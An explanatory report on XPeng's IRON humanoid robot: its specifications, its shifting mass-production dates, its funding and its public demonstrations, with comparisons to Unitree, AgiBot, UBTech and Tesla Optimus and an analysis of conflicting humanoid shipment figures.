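# XPeng's IRON humanoid robot, its rivals and China's embodied-AI policy

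## What XPeng has announced: the robot and its production dates

IRON is a humanoid robot from XPeng, a Chinese electric-car company based in Guangzhou. XPeng first showed a robot called IRON in November 2024, brought out a redesigned one a year later, and in November 2026 presented the version it intends to manufacture from January 2027. The first robots will go to XPeng's own car showrooms, and a launch for business customers should follow in the second quarter of 2027.

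XPeng treats cars and robots as two branches of what it calls "physical AI". The more common term is embodied AI (in Chinese policy, "embodied intelligence"), meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. A company that already builds cars with cameras, AI chips and driving software can reuse much of this technology in a robot, along with its suppliers and quality control. He Xiaopeng, XPeng's chairman and chief executive, also has a defensive reason for building robots. According to *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026), a report by the car-industry news service Gasgoo, he expects the greatest threat to carmakers to come from companies that master robotics first and then turn to cars.

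Almost all published figures on IRON are XPeng's own specifications rather than test results, and they come from its releases or from press reports of He Xiaopeng's presentations.

### The robot, part by part

The November 2026 version is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg. The fullest description is in *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西). The skeleton is made of high-strength steel and a magnesium-aluminium alloy. XPeng has surrounded it with a soft layer of varying firmness, then a skin that covers the joints. XPeng's releases describe this outer body as a fully enclosed, flexible lattice. It makes the robot look more human and covers the gaps between moving parts.

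A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move. A hinge has one, and a ball joint like the human shoulder has three. XPeng counts 76 in IRON, more than half of them in the hands. Each hand has 21, the neck has three, and the waist and hips have nine, which leaves 22 for the rest of the body. The hands are about the size of a grown man's and are dexterous, meaning they have several separately driven fingers for handling objects as a person does. XPeng lists 33 kinds of operation for them, including gripping, assembling and shifting an object within the hand. Its examples are picking up a potato crisp and taking out an egg.

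More than 1,500 touch points serve the same purpose. A robot that can feel an object start to slip can tighten its grip before dropping it. XPeng says the touch points cover over 80% of the robot's "core" areas, which include only parts of the hands, arms, hips, legs and feet. 智东西 reported that the company was still developing the sensing of pressure, friction and slip. The robot's other sensors are four cameras, an ultrasonic sensor and nine microphones. The microphones let IRON locate someone speaking and hold a conversation at about five metres.

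IRON has three Turing chips, which XPeng designed itself, with a combined computing speed of 2,250 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), or 750 each. XPeng gave the same total for the three Turing chips in its L03 Ultra car. IRON's chips run several AI models. The central one is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements; another handles conversation. 快科技's *全球第一条！小鹏人形机器人自动化产线启用* (2026), a bulletin from the news site Kuai Keji, put the largest model that IRON can run on board at 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

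Running the models on board shortens the robot's reaction time and keeps data inside the machine. It also lets the robot find its way without a network once it has walked through a place and mapped it. In its release about the production line, XPENG (2026) stated that IRON can carry out complex tasks autonomously, without full or partial remote control by a person (teleoperation). Computing speed alone cannot support that claim. Faster computing lets the robot run a larger model, but the robot may still do a shop assistant's job poorly.

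XPeng plans to power IRON with a solid-state battery, which has a solid electrolyte instead of the usual liquid one. Twenty minutes of charging should give 90 minutes of work, and IRON can dock with its charger unaided. XPeng advertises this as round-the-clock availability. By its figures, the robot would work for about 19.6 hours a day and charge for the other 4.4.

Staff can control or stop the robot through an app, physical buttons on its body, or a remote with an emergency stop. If someone pushes IRON, it should adjust its posture or brace itself with its hands. If it still falls, it bends its knees, which XPeng says reduces the impact energy by about 40%. It then checks itself for faults and either stands up and resumes work or, if the fall was serious, cuts its own power and alerts an administrator.

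### From 200 degrees of freedom to 76

Sources give three different totals for IRON's degrees of freedom. Gulf News' *Meet ‘Iron’* gave 200 for the first robot, and XPENG (2025) repeated the number in April 2025 as "60 joints, 200 degrees of freedom". Those two figures are inconsistent on the ordinary definition. A joint that only turns has at most three degrees of freedom, so 60 such joints have at most 180, and XPeng must have either counted something else or used a different counting method.

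The redesigned robot of November 2025 had 82 degrees of freedom, with 22 in each hand, according to CGTN's *Chinese EV maker XPENG unveils Next-Gen IRON humanoid at its AI Day* (2025). By 24 August 2026 the total was 76, with 21 in each hand, according to an announcement covered for Gasgoo in Monika's *XPENG's humanoid robotics unit raises over $900 million in first funding round* (2026). At about the same time, XPENG was still advertising "more than 82" for its stand at the IFA trade fair in Berlin. In May, eWeek's *China’s XPENG Plans Humanoid Robot Mass Production by 2026* (2026) still gave the old figure of 200.

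Sources also disagree on other figures. CGTN gave the robot shown in November 2025 3,000 TOPS of computing power, while Monika's *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON* gave it 2,250 at the same event. On 17 September 2026, 快科技 listed IRON at 178 cm and 70 kg, but ten weeks later the figures were 170 cm and 62 kg. It seems more likely that the September report used an older specification than that XPeng made the robot smaller and lighter so quickly.

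The drop from 82 to 76 degrees of freedom is probably a sign that XPeng is preparing the design for production. The hands lost two and the rest of the body lost four. Fewer degrees of freedom generally mean fewer motors and gears to buy, fit and repair. Neither the drop nor the earlier figure of 200 shows how capable the robot is. The number limits which postures and grips are mechanically possible, but it doesn't measure strength, precision or durability, or whether the software can use all those joints. For example, IRON's hands have 42 of the 76 degrees of freedom, yet He Xiaopeng names them as one of the robot's weak points.

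### The production dates

Mass production here means repeated manufacture on a production line. Companies use the term without an agreed minimum volume.

In spring 2025, XPeng was aiming to mass-produce its humanoid robot in 2026, according to Newsgd's *XPeng's AI humanoid robot aiming for mass production in 2026*. At its November 2025 event, it narrowed the target to the end of 2026. He Xiaopeng repeated this target in a letter to all staff on 24 February 2026, adding that XPeng wanted to be the first company in the world to make advanced humanoids on a large scale (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026) gave the fourth quarter. XPeng moved the date into 2027 only at its technology day on 25 November 2026, which TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) summarised. Two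 days later, at the Guangzhou motor show, XPeng added a date for the global launch, according to ifanr's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026).

| Date of statement | Start of mass production | First use and sale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 2026 | Training in factories already under way | Newsgd |
| 5 November 2025 | By the end of 2026 | Museums, car showrooms and shopping centres first | Monika |
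| 24 February 2026 | By the end of 2026 | Guided tours and retail help during 2026 | Internet Info Agency |
| May 2026 | By the end of 2026 | XPeng stores in the first quarter of 2027 | eWeek |
| June 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Delivery to commercial clients worldwide by 2027 | Gasgoo |
| 9 September 2026 | By the end of 2026 (line opened the day before) | XPeng's own sites first; sales in 2027 | XPENG |
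| 17 September 2026 | End of 2026, with a capacity target above 1,000 a month | XPeng's own sites first; sales in 2027 | 快科技 |
| 25 November 2026 | January 2027, for "hardware" | XPeng stores in the first quarter, launch in the second; homes around 2029 or later | TechNode |
| 27 November 2026 | January 2027, for "hardware" | As above, with a global launch in the second half of 2027 | ifanr |

XPeng has therefore delayed the start of mass production from the end of 2026 at the latest to January 2027, a delay of at most a month. By May, it had already moved the robot's regular work in shops from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, a delay of at most three months. Sales are still due in 2027.

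This delay is small by the industry's standards, but the change in wording is more important. In September XPeng spoke of production at scale, with more than 1,000 robots a month. In November it spoke of *hardware* mass production, and the timetable reported by TechNode and ifanr gives no volume. XPeng could meet the January date with a few dozen robots whose bodies are finished, leaving their abilities to be added later through software updates.

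The opening of the production line on 8 September is the best-established event in this chronology. The Guangzhou factory had begun small-batch trial production in July, and at the opening an IRON walked off the new line. XPeng says machines carry out more than 80% of the line's core processes. That would be unusual, because makers of humanoids have so far assembled them in small batches and partly by hand, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

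Electrek's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* praised the production line but objected that a single robot walking off it is not mass production, and that XPeng had not yet delivered one to a paying customer. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* made the same point about volume and noted that nobody had independently verified XPeng's claim that the line was the world's first of its kind. It still considered a working line better evidence of serious intent than another prototype. He Xiaopeng conceded that the step might seem small. In late November, eleven weeks after the opening, he announced that the first IRON unit had passed production validation, a step that comes before volume manufacture.

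Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that XPeng has since claimed a first purchase order, but does not name the buyer. An order does not mean that a robot has been delivered, and even shipping robots would not fully answer Electrek's objection, because the first ones will go to XPeng itself.

### Line speed and the million-robot target

Faisal also reported that the line should finish one robot every 2.5 minutes at full capacity. The figure is shaky because it comes from a small technology site, Paktechstan, and doesn't appear in XPeng's own release on the line. It is still worth working through because XPeng has announced targets of more than 1,000 robots a month and, by 2030, a million a year.

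A line that finishes one robot every 2.5 minutes holds many robots at once, each at a different station, so each robot takes longer than 2.5 minutes to build. At that rate, a thousand robots would take about 42 hours of line time. A line that never stopped would make about 210,000 robots a year, so making a million a year would take five lines. Real factories do stop, and a line running two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year would make 96,000 robots, so XPeng would need eleven lines.

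The monthly target looks low beside these numbers. At one robot every 2.5 minutes, the line would make 1,000 robots in about 42 hours, so it would stand idle for about 94% of the month if XPeng wanted only 1,000. Either the 2.5-minute figure describes the factory at a much later stage, or something other than the line limits output.

The supply of parts could limit production. If each degree of freedom needs its own motor, 1,000 robots a month need 76,000 motors, most of them small enough to fit in a robot's hand, and all have to arrive on time and within tolerance. Quality could also limit production. *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体* (2026), a column by the business outlet Chuangye Zuiqianxian (创业最前线), lists measures that matter in moving from opening a line to producing at scale, including the share of robots that pass inspection first time, the hours a robot runs without a fault, how often a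 person has to take over, and the cost of maintenance. TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026) cautioned that car-making methods carry over only in part to a machine with so many precision components, and that the efficiency and cost of mass production remained untested.

At 1,000 robots a month, XPeng would soon depend on outside customers. It has just over 1,300 sales and service outlets worldwide and could put a robot in every one within six weeks.

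### Jobs, limits and price

Early footage showed IRON doing factory work, and in spring 2025 XPeng spoke of using it for precise assembly-line operations. By November 2025, the company planned instead to start with guided tours and shopping assistance in showrooms and move to factories and homes later.

He Xiaopeng's explanation comes second-hand, from a thread on the Motley Fool investors' forum titled *Xpeng AI Day XXXX*. According to this summary, XPeng spent a year testing IRON in its own manufacturing on what it took to be the easiest human task to replace, tightening screws with a power tool. The robot did worse than employees, above all on cost, because repairs and replacements were expensive. The wording may not be exact, but the account fits the change in XPeng's plans and makes economic sense. A humanoid on an assembly line has to keep up with the line and compete with practised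 workers and sturdier industrial robots. In a showroom, it can break down without stopping other work, and its human appearance has some commercial value.

The first jobs are therefore receiving visitors, explaining cars and guiding tours, along with some patrolling and carrying small items. Training, livestreaming and hosting events may follow. XPeng is still pursuing industrial uses, and in November 2025 it announced trials in inspection work at the steelmaker Baosteel. He Xiaopeng thinks the robot could be widely used in homes around 2029 or later, but only if it is safe and can do practical tasks.

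He has been fairly open about what IRON cannot do. It withstands splashes but not rain, and its hands cannot yet use many tools. "It certainly won't be a perfect employee," he said in November, and he recommended it for stable, repetitive tasks. An XPeng spokesperson had told Newsgd in 2025 that precise handling of objects would decide whether a humanoid is commercially viable. By that standard, XPeng will start production before it has shown that IRON is viable. It can do so because it chose reception work, which requires little precise handling.

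XPeng wants customers to pay for software subscriptions and tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of a model, as well as for the robot itself. It may also charge for particular services. Outside developers could sell skills for IRON through an online store. XPeng will publish prices at the launch. Its co-president Brian Gu has said the robot will be priced in the same range as one of the company's cars, according to Faisal. Those prices vary widely. The MONA M03 sells in the class between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, and pre-sale prices for the G9L started at 259,800. XPeng also expects a much higher gross margin on each robot than on its cars, but nobody outside the company can check that without a price, a production cost or a repair record.

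### Money and management

On 24 August 2026 XPeng announced that its robotics subsidiary, Dogotix, was raising more than $900 million at a valuation of over $6.3 billion, which it described as the largest single private funding round in Chinese embodied AI. The investment firm IDG Capital led the round, and the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba joined as strategic investors. According to Yicai Global's *Xpeng's Robotics Unit to Secure Over USD900 Million in First Fundraiser*, $600 million came from external investors, $200 million from XPeng, and $100 million from entities that He Xiaopeng and other executives control. XPeng keeps 82% of the subsidiary, or 68.4% if the executives use their rights to buy more shares.

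The outside investors have put a real price on the business, but they bought less than a tenth of it, and a third of the round came from people and a company already committed to the project. XPeng will spend the money on research, model training, data collection, factories and sales abroad. He Xiaopeng put spending on robot research and development in 2026 at nearly 3 billion yuan (roughly $440 million), and at that rate the whole round would last about two years. Nearly 10,000 people from the car division also support the work. The parent company has little money to spare, having lost 1.3 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026.

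He Xiaopeng had taken direct charge of the robot unit on 10 June, after a year in which he reportedly gave it one day a week. In a memo to staff, he compared the moment to the eve of the launch of the G3, XPeng's first production car, eight years earlier. He thought the direction was clear but execution and profit were still hard. Gasgoo explained the move as an attempt to break down barriers between departments and focus the whole group's resources on the production target. That target was then the fourth quarter of 2026, but XPeng has since moved it to January.

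## What the public demonstrations showed

XPeng has demonstrated IRON in public several times since November 2025. A demonstration can show whether the robot is real, whether it balances reliably, whether it acts without teleoperation or a preprogrammed routine, and whether it can do useful work. Showing one of these does not establish the others, because a real robot can still fall over and one that never falls may only be replaying a dance.

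Autonomy is the hardest of these for an audience to judge. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes three kinds of control. In a preprogrammed routine, the robot replays movements that engineers fixed in advance, as dancing robots often do. Under teleoperation, a person controls the robot and may wear a motion-capture suit whose movements it copies. An autonomous robot controls itself in real time using sensor data. A robot can combine all three, for example by balancing itself while following a preprogrammed route and then copying an operator's wave.

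### The walk and the cut leg, November 2025

On 5 November 2025, the redesigned IRON walked across a stage in Guangzhou like a fashion model, and many viewers concluded that XPeng had put a woman in a costume. One commenter quoted in newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* wrote, "You can literally see her ears through the fabric." The suspicion had a precedent, since Tesla had introduced its humanoid, Optimus, in 2021 with a man in a spandex suit on stage.

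Reports disagree on when XPeng replied. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot* says staff cut the robot open during the first presentation. City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* gives a more careful sequence: the walk on Wednesday 5 November, a video of IRON's insides on Thursday morning, and the cutting at another live event on Thursday evening. Other accounts fit this order. newmobility.news describes a second demonstration about a day after the first, and Circuit Digest's *XPENG’s Next-Gen IRON Humanoid Needed to Prove It Wasn’t Human* quotes He Xiaopeng saying his robotics team had fetched him early that morning to film the proof.

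In the video, He Xiaopeng unzipped the robot's back to show the machinery, according to KMJournal. That proved XPeng had such a machine, but not that the same machine had done the walk. The evening's demonstration was better evidence because staff cut the covering off one leg in front of an audience while IRON was powered up, and the robot then walked with the mechanism exposed. XPeng had decided on this an hour beforehand and had never tried it. A presenter quoted by Rude Vulture (2026), a minor website, said the robot team strongly opposed the idea because IRON might fall or be damaged. He Xiaopeng said he hoped it was the last time XPeng would have to prove the robot was real.

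IRON is a real robot, but Dao Insights reports that some people online still thought the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg. One open leg cannot refute this by itself. However, the theory must also account for the machinery in the back, and later appearances make it even less plausible. *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* (Parvez, 2026) describes an IRON walking out of its assembly area. XPeng had eight IRONs at the Guangzhou motor show on 27 November 2026, according to *XPENG showcases eight IRON robots at Auto Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026).

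The two days of demonstrations in November 2025 showed little else. IRON took a few short walks on a flat stage, which reveal almost nothing about how often it falls, and it did no work. newmobility.news called the demonstrations tightly choreographed and noted that no raw footage of the robot away from the stage had appeared. XPeng still gained a good deal from them, with its Hong Kong shares rising nearly 9% on the Thursday, after the video came out.

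### The fall in Shenzhen, January 2026

On 31 January 2026, IRON appeared in a shopping mall for the first time, at MixC in Shenzhen Bay. It walked to the middle of the stage, turned to face the crowd, lifted an arm and fell over. The Standard reported that the robot could not get up on its own and that staff had to carry it away.

Accounts disagree about which way IRON fell. Ngo (2026), in *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*, describes it tumbling forward. Tangermann (2026), in *Chinese Humanoid Robot Does a Demon Twist and Faceplants With a Thud*, also says it landed on its face, after its back twisted unnaturally. Stuff (2026) reports that it dropped backwards, as though it had lost power. Rude Vulture's account may explain the disagreement. It says IRON toppled backwards, a staff member tried to catch it, and the robot ended face down. None of these accounts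 gives a technical cause.

The robot had walked several times that day without trouble, so the fall doesn't show that IRON was generally unable to walk. But a handful of successful walks is too few to establish how often it falls. After ten walks without a fall, the true rate could still be as high as one fall in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. XPeng would need about 300 consecutive walks without a fall to show that IRON falls less than once in a hundred. Even at one in a hundred, a robot that crossed a showroom 50 times a day would fall every other day on average. The robot in Shenzhen weighed about 70 kg, which is heavy enough to hurt someone when it falls.

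Tangermann, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that XPeng continued its promotion the next day with IRON strapped to a frame. The frame was a sensible precaution, but it also suggests that the engineers had not fixed the fault overnight, or at least did not trust the repair in front of a crowd.

He Xiaopeng replied on the social network Weibo that the fall reminded him of how children learn to walk, standing firm after they fall and then beginning to run. The comparison is a little generous, since a child learns from the fall itself, while IRON improves only if engineers find the cause and change the hardware or software. According to TechNode's summary, an XPeng vice-president said the fall had eased the public's suspicion that a human performer was inside the robot. That is a fair point about whether the robot is real, but the fall also hurt its reputation for balance.

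### Questions and answers on stage, November 2026

IRON's appearance on 25 November 2026 differed from earlier demonstrations because the robot talked. It walked on stage before an audience of more than 2,000 and gave a speech in Chinese and English. *小鹏机器人IRON可对话，能中英文演讲* (The Beijing News, 2026) quotes its opening lines, in which it said it was nervous but could not blush. 快科技 reported that He Xiaopeng's voice broke when he recalled the doubts of the year before.

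The speech could have been written in advance, so the conversation that followed is more informative. ifeng Tech's *小鹏IRON无需人工遥控完成随机问答* (2026), from the Phoenix news site's technology desk, describes open questions from Chinese and foreign journalists. One asked whether IRON or He Xiaopeng was cleverer, and another asked in English where in Britain the robot would most like to travel. He Xiaopeng then asked the robot what colour his clothes were. XPeng says it did not record the exchanges beforehand and that nobody controlled the robot remotely.

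XPeng is still the only source for that claim. TechNode attributed it to the company, while Xinhua's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026) reported only that IRON had interacted live with XPeng's chairman. None of these reports mentions an outside engineer checking the robot's connections or explains how XPeng chose the journalists who asked questions.

If the claim is true, IRON could pick out speech in a full hall, understand it in two languages and answer without a script, which it had not shown in its earlier appearances. By late 2026, though, software without a body could do the same, and the questions about Britain and He Xiaopeng's intelligence could be answered without a body. Only the question about clothes tested whether the robot could use its cameras, and the evidence on its answer is weak. The first ifeng Tech report says that IRON recognised the colour, but neither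 that report nor ifeng Tech's *跟何小鹏比谁更聪明？* (2026), published the same afternoon, names it. The second report quotes the robot as calling the outfit "professional and appropriate", a description that would fit almost anything a chairman wears on stage.

The conversation was closer to useful work than the catwalk, because XPeng wants IRON to start as a showroom assistant, a job that involves a lot of talking. But the reports describe no customer with a real request and no object for IRON to fetch. Two days later, the robot hosted XPeng's press conference at the motor show. Motorionline's *XPENG IRON conduce la conferenza stampa di Guangzhou 2026* (2026) presented this as a world first for the car industry. Hosting a press conference is weaker evidence of autonomy than answering unexpected questions, because a press conference follows a planned order.

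### Why a fluent walk says little about general ability

Engineers can train a robot's walk separately from everything else it does. XPeng trained IRON's walk on several hundred million frames of human movement, according to ifeng Tech. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for video, each hundred million frames would last about 930 hours.

In one widely used method, a simulated robot tries to copy recorded human movements. The training program gives it a higher score the more closely its joints match the person's and the longer it stays upright. After a very large number of attempts, the resulting controller can reproduce the gait and correct for small disturbances, such as an uneven floor. Engineers then transfer the controller to the real robot, where it adjusts the joints many times a second. The robot is autonomous in the narrow sense that nobody is controlling its legs.

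The controller has not been trained to find a customer's car or pick up a set of keys. Someone can still decide where the robot walks and when it lifts an arm, and Ngo describes the Shenzhen appearance as a choreographed stage walk. The robot's elegant gait may therefore reflect good recordings of people who move elegantly. Handling objects also requires data on touch and on where things are in space. Both remain scarce, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

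### Disputes over other companies' robots

MERICS considers Chinese companies' humanoid demonstrations misleading in general. It argues that the robots shown dancing, kickboxing and using their hands seldom act autonomously in real time and are usually preprogrammed or teleoperated. This claim deserves some weight as the judgement of specialists, but it is not a count of demonstrations. The only source MERICS cites for it is a paper on a single teleoperation system, TWIST, in which a robot imitates an operator's whole-body movements.

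TWIST also makes walking a less reliable sign that a robot has no remote operator. Hubicki's interviewer wrote in 2024 that walking had to be autonomous or preprogrammed, because a distant operator could not sense the robot tipping and correct it in time. With whole-body imitation, the operator supplies the movement and the robot's own controller handles the balance.

The best-documented case of hidden teleoperation comes from the United States, where Tesla let guests mingle with its Optimus robots at an event near Los Angeles in October 2024. The robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. People familiar with the matter said employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, according to Telecomlive's *Tesla’s optimus bots remotely operated by humans at recent cybercab event*. The robots walked without outside control. An engineer told one guest much the same, according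 to Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*.

Hubicki and other roboticists recognised the teleoperation at once from the way the arms moved. Each robot also had a different voice and replied immediately, with matching gestures. Tesla had not claimed full autonomy, and at least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. But Tesla kept the operators out of view, and a guest who didn't ask would have thought Optimus was years more advanced than it was.

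The episode has affected how people interpret later accidents. In December 2025 an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some over, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Some viewers thought they had seen an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, noted that the cause was unknown and that Tesla had not immediately responded. Two months earlier Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that AI, not a remote operator, controlled Optimus when it performed martial arts. Outsiders had only the company's statement as evidence for this, as they did for XPeng's claim about the stage conversation.

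On 12 November 2025 the Chinese robot maker UBTech published a video of hundreds of its Walker S2 humanoids turning their heads in unison, waving and marching into shipping containers. Two days later Brett Adcock, the head of the American robot company Figure, wrote that only the robot in front was real. He thought the reflections of ceiling lights on the others showed that they were computer-generated. UBTech answered that the footage was "100 percent real", according to Newsgd's *Doubts on China's robotics strength*, and released a single unedited take with its original sound. Ngo (2025) reported in *‘It is fake’* that a drone had filmed the take and that Adcock remained unconvinced.

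Figure competes with UBTech, so both men's companies had something to gain. Still, a continuous drone shot is considerably better evidence than an argument from reflections, and it makes Adcock's accusation look weak. But even a genuine video of this kind shows only that the robots exist and can move together. Hundreds of machines waving in perfect time are almost certainly following a preprogrammed routine. The Express Tribune discussed XPeng's and UBTech's troubles alongside those of EngineAI, another Chinese company that had to deny staging a demonstration.

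### Tests that would tell the difference

Uncut footage at normal speed includes a robot's failures, but it cannot show whether someone in another room is controlling the robot. XPeng could rule out remote control by repeating the question session with all of IRON's wireless links switched off and an outside observer present. If IRON runs its models on board, as XPeng says, it should still be able to answer.

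The natural way to test whether a robot is following a script is to give it a task it has not seen before. An outsider might put an unfamiliar object on a table, move the table, and ask the robot to bring the object to someone. The outsider has to choose the task after the engineers have finished their preparations, and should try several tasks, because one success could be luck.

Success rates are meaningful only if the company counts every attempt, under conditions it states beforehand. The count should include each time a person catches the robot, restarts it or takes over the controls. The organisers of a robot half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025 penalised such help. A robot from the start-up Noetix crossed the line third but dropped to fourth because its team had used three substitutes and received a penalty of more than an hour, Fortune reported. A comparable record for a showroom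 robot would show how many visitors asked it for something in a week, how many got it, and how often an employee had to step in.

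## How IRON compares with Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech and Tesla Optimus

XPeng is entering a market where three Chinese companies already ship humanoids in large numbers. Unitree, from Hangzhou, sells cheap robots, mainly for research and teaching. AgiBot, a three-year-old company in Shanghai, ships more humanoids than anyone else. UBTech, from Shenzhen, concentrates on factories. Tesla is the rival most like XPeng, since it also makes cars, designs its own chips and keeps its first robots for itself.

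| | IRON (XPeng) | Unitree | AgiBot | UBTech | Optimus (Tesla) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | No total published; small batches since July 2026 | 5,511 shipped in 2025; 5,900 to just over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | About 5,100 shipped in 2025; 8,400 to 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | 1,079 full-size robots sold in 2025; about 970 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 | Output of several hundred a week in August 2026 |
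| Price | Unannounced; XPeng promises the range of its cars | About €11,650 for the G1 model | Varies by model; rental also available | About 760,000 yuan of revenue per full-size robot in 2025, services included | Not yet on sale |
| Main customers | XPeng itself | Researchers, schools, performers | Event rental firms, data centres for robot training, manufacturers | Car and electronics makers, data centres for robot training | Tesla itself |
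| Work outside demonstrations | Screw-tightening trial in XPeng's own plants, since abandoned | Mostly research and teaching | Electronics and car-parts production lines | Handling, sorting, assembly and inspection on trial lines | Specific tasks in supervised areas of Tesla's factories |
| Computing chips | XPeng's own | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | Tesla's own |
| Greatest known weakness | No working record with outside customers | Reliance on one small model | Much of its volume goes to shows and data collection | High price for slow work | Fragile hands; cannot generalise to new tasks |

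### Why the shipment counts disagree

Five organisations have published totals for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. Smart Analytics Global, a research firm in San Francisco, counted about 19,100 humanoids worldwide, according to Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. The market-research company IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

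Two Chinese industry bodies gave much higher figures for China alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance put Chinese makers' shipments above 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 put China's shipments above 40,000, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a humanoid. Counterpoint does not state its definition, but it ranks Galbot third, and Galbot's range includes a two-armed robot on wheels. AgiBot's humanoid range also includes half-size and wheeled models, according to Werner in *Omdia*.

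The firms' growth rates imply that IDC counted about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025, Smart Analytics 5,100 and Counterpoint about 5,500. IDC had the lowest total of the three in 2025 and the highest in 2026. A new kind of robot could explain that reversal, but a fixed difference in definition would not. IDC noted that small, cheap humanoids for the home had begun to ship, and the other two firms may have left some of them out.

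The 40,000 figure is harder to believe. The committee did not disclose its method (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Counterpoint estimates that AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 16,700, so the other Chinese makers would need to have shipped more than 23,000 to reach 40,000. Yet the fifth-largest company in Counterpoint's ranking shipped only 650. The committee may have included orders or small companion robots. UBTech announced 13,361 orders for its U1 home robot by 30 June (杭, 2026, *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？*), and orders on that scale would fill most of the gap. Until the committee explains its method, the three research firms' totals are the better guide.

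Smart Analytics and the committee both give Chinese makers about 97% of the world total. This is a share of the robots made, while lower percentages in other reports usually refer to the share bought by customers in China. IDC found that China accounted for 77.9% of the market, and Smart Analytics attributed more than 85% of demand to Chinese customers.

Company filings are more reliable than any of these estimates. Unitree's listing prospectus, as 廖 summarises it, shows that in 2025 the company built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Some customers had not yet formally accepted their robots by year-end. Unitree's total for the year therefore varies by about 500, depending on whether one counts robots built, shipped or sold.

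The prospectus also changes the ranking for 2025. The consultancy Omdia had put AgiBot first with over 5,100 robots and Unitree second with 4,200, according to CGTN (2026), so it undercounted Unitree by about 1,300. Smart Analytics uses the higher figure for Unitree and concludes that AgiBot overtook it in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint has AgiBot leading in both years, but both firms now put it ahead by about 2,500 robots.

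The totals don't show how many robots do useful work. IDC found that research and education, performances and government data-collection centres took 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. Counterpoint's categories differ slightly, but it also puts entertainment, research and data production above 60%. According to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), Smart Analytics puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, which seems to contradict both. The most likely explanation is that Smart Analytics counts robots that companies rent out for parties as commercial. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13% and warehousing at 5%, which comes to about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months, many of them for trials.

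### Unitree: low prices and a stock-market listing

Unitree's G1 costs about €11,650, or a little under 100,000 yuan. MERICS compares it with Boston Dynamics' Atlas at over €120,000 and Tesla's Optimus at about €25,800. The comparison overstates Unitree's price advantage, because the G1 is small and Tesla does not yet sell Optimus. Still, no other company has sold so many humanoids so cheaply, and Counterpoint describes Unitree as consistently profitable.

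Unitree's choice of customers explains much of its success. Universities buy the G1 for experiments, and performance companies buy it to dance. Neither needs the robot to replace an employee, so Unitree could grow before its robots could do ordinary jobs. But a factory owner can learn very little from these sales about whether the robots can do factory work. According to a news report quoted by Human Progress, Smart Analytics found that Unitree's sales were still concentrated in the G1, with education, research and performance making up a substantial share.

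Unitree listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on 19 August 2026 (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). At the offer price of 150.8 yuan a share, the company was worth around 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion. Five days later, XPeng announced the funding round that valued its robot subsidiary at over $6.3 billion, about 70% of Unitree's offer value, although the subsidiary had yet to deliver a humanoid to a paying customer.

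### AgiBot: volume and data

AgiBot made its 15,000th robot on 28 June 2026, less than three months after its 10,000th, according to Global Times. That is more than 1,600 a month, well above the 1,000 a month that XPeng set as a target in September.

AgiBot sells several lines of robots. Its small X2 is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for events, while its G2 works in groups on production lines at the consumer electronics maker Longcheer Technology and the car components maker Joyson Electronics. AgiBot told Global Times that its robots were going into electronics manufacturing, logistics and commercial services. That list leaves out entertainment, which Counterpoint considers an important market for the X2.

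AgiBot also builds sites where robots perform tasks in different settings to generate the training data that the industry lacks. A company with thousands of robots can produce such data itself. But this means part of the current demand for humanoids comes from the effort to make them useful, and that demand could shrink if the data do not lead to better robots.

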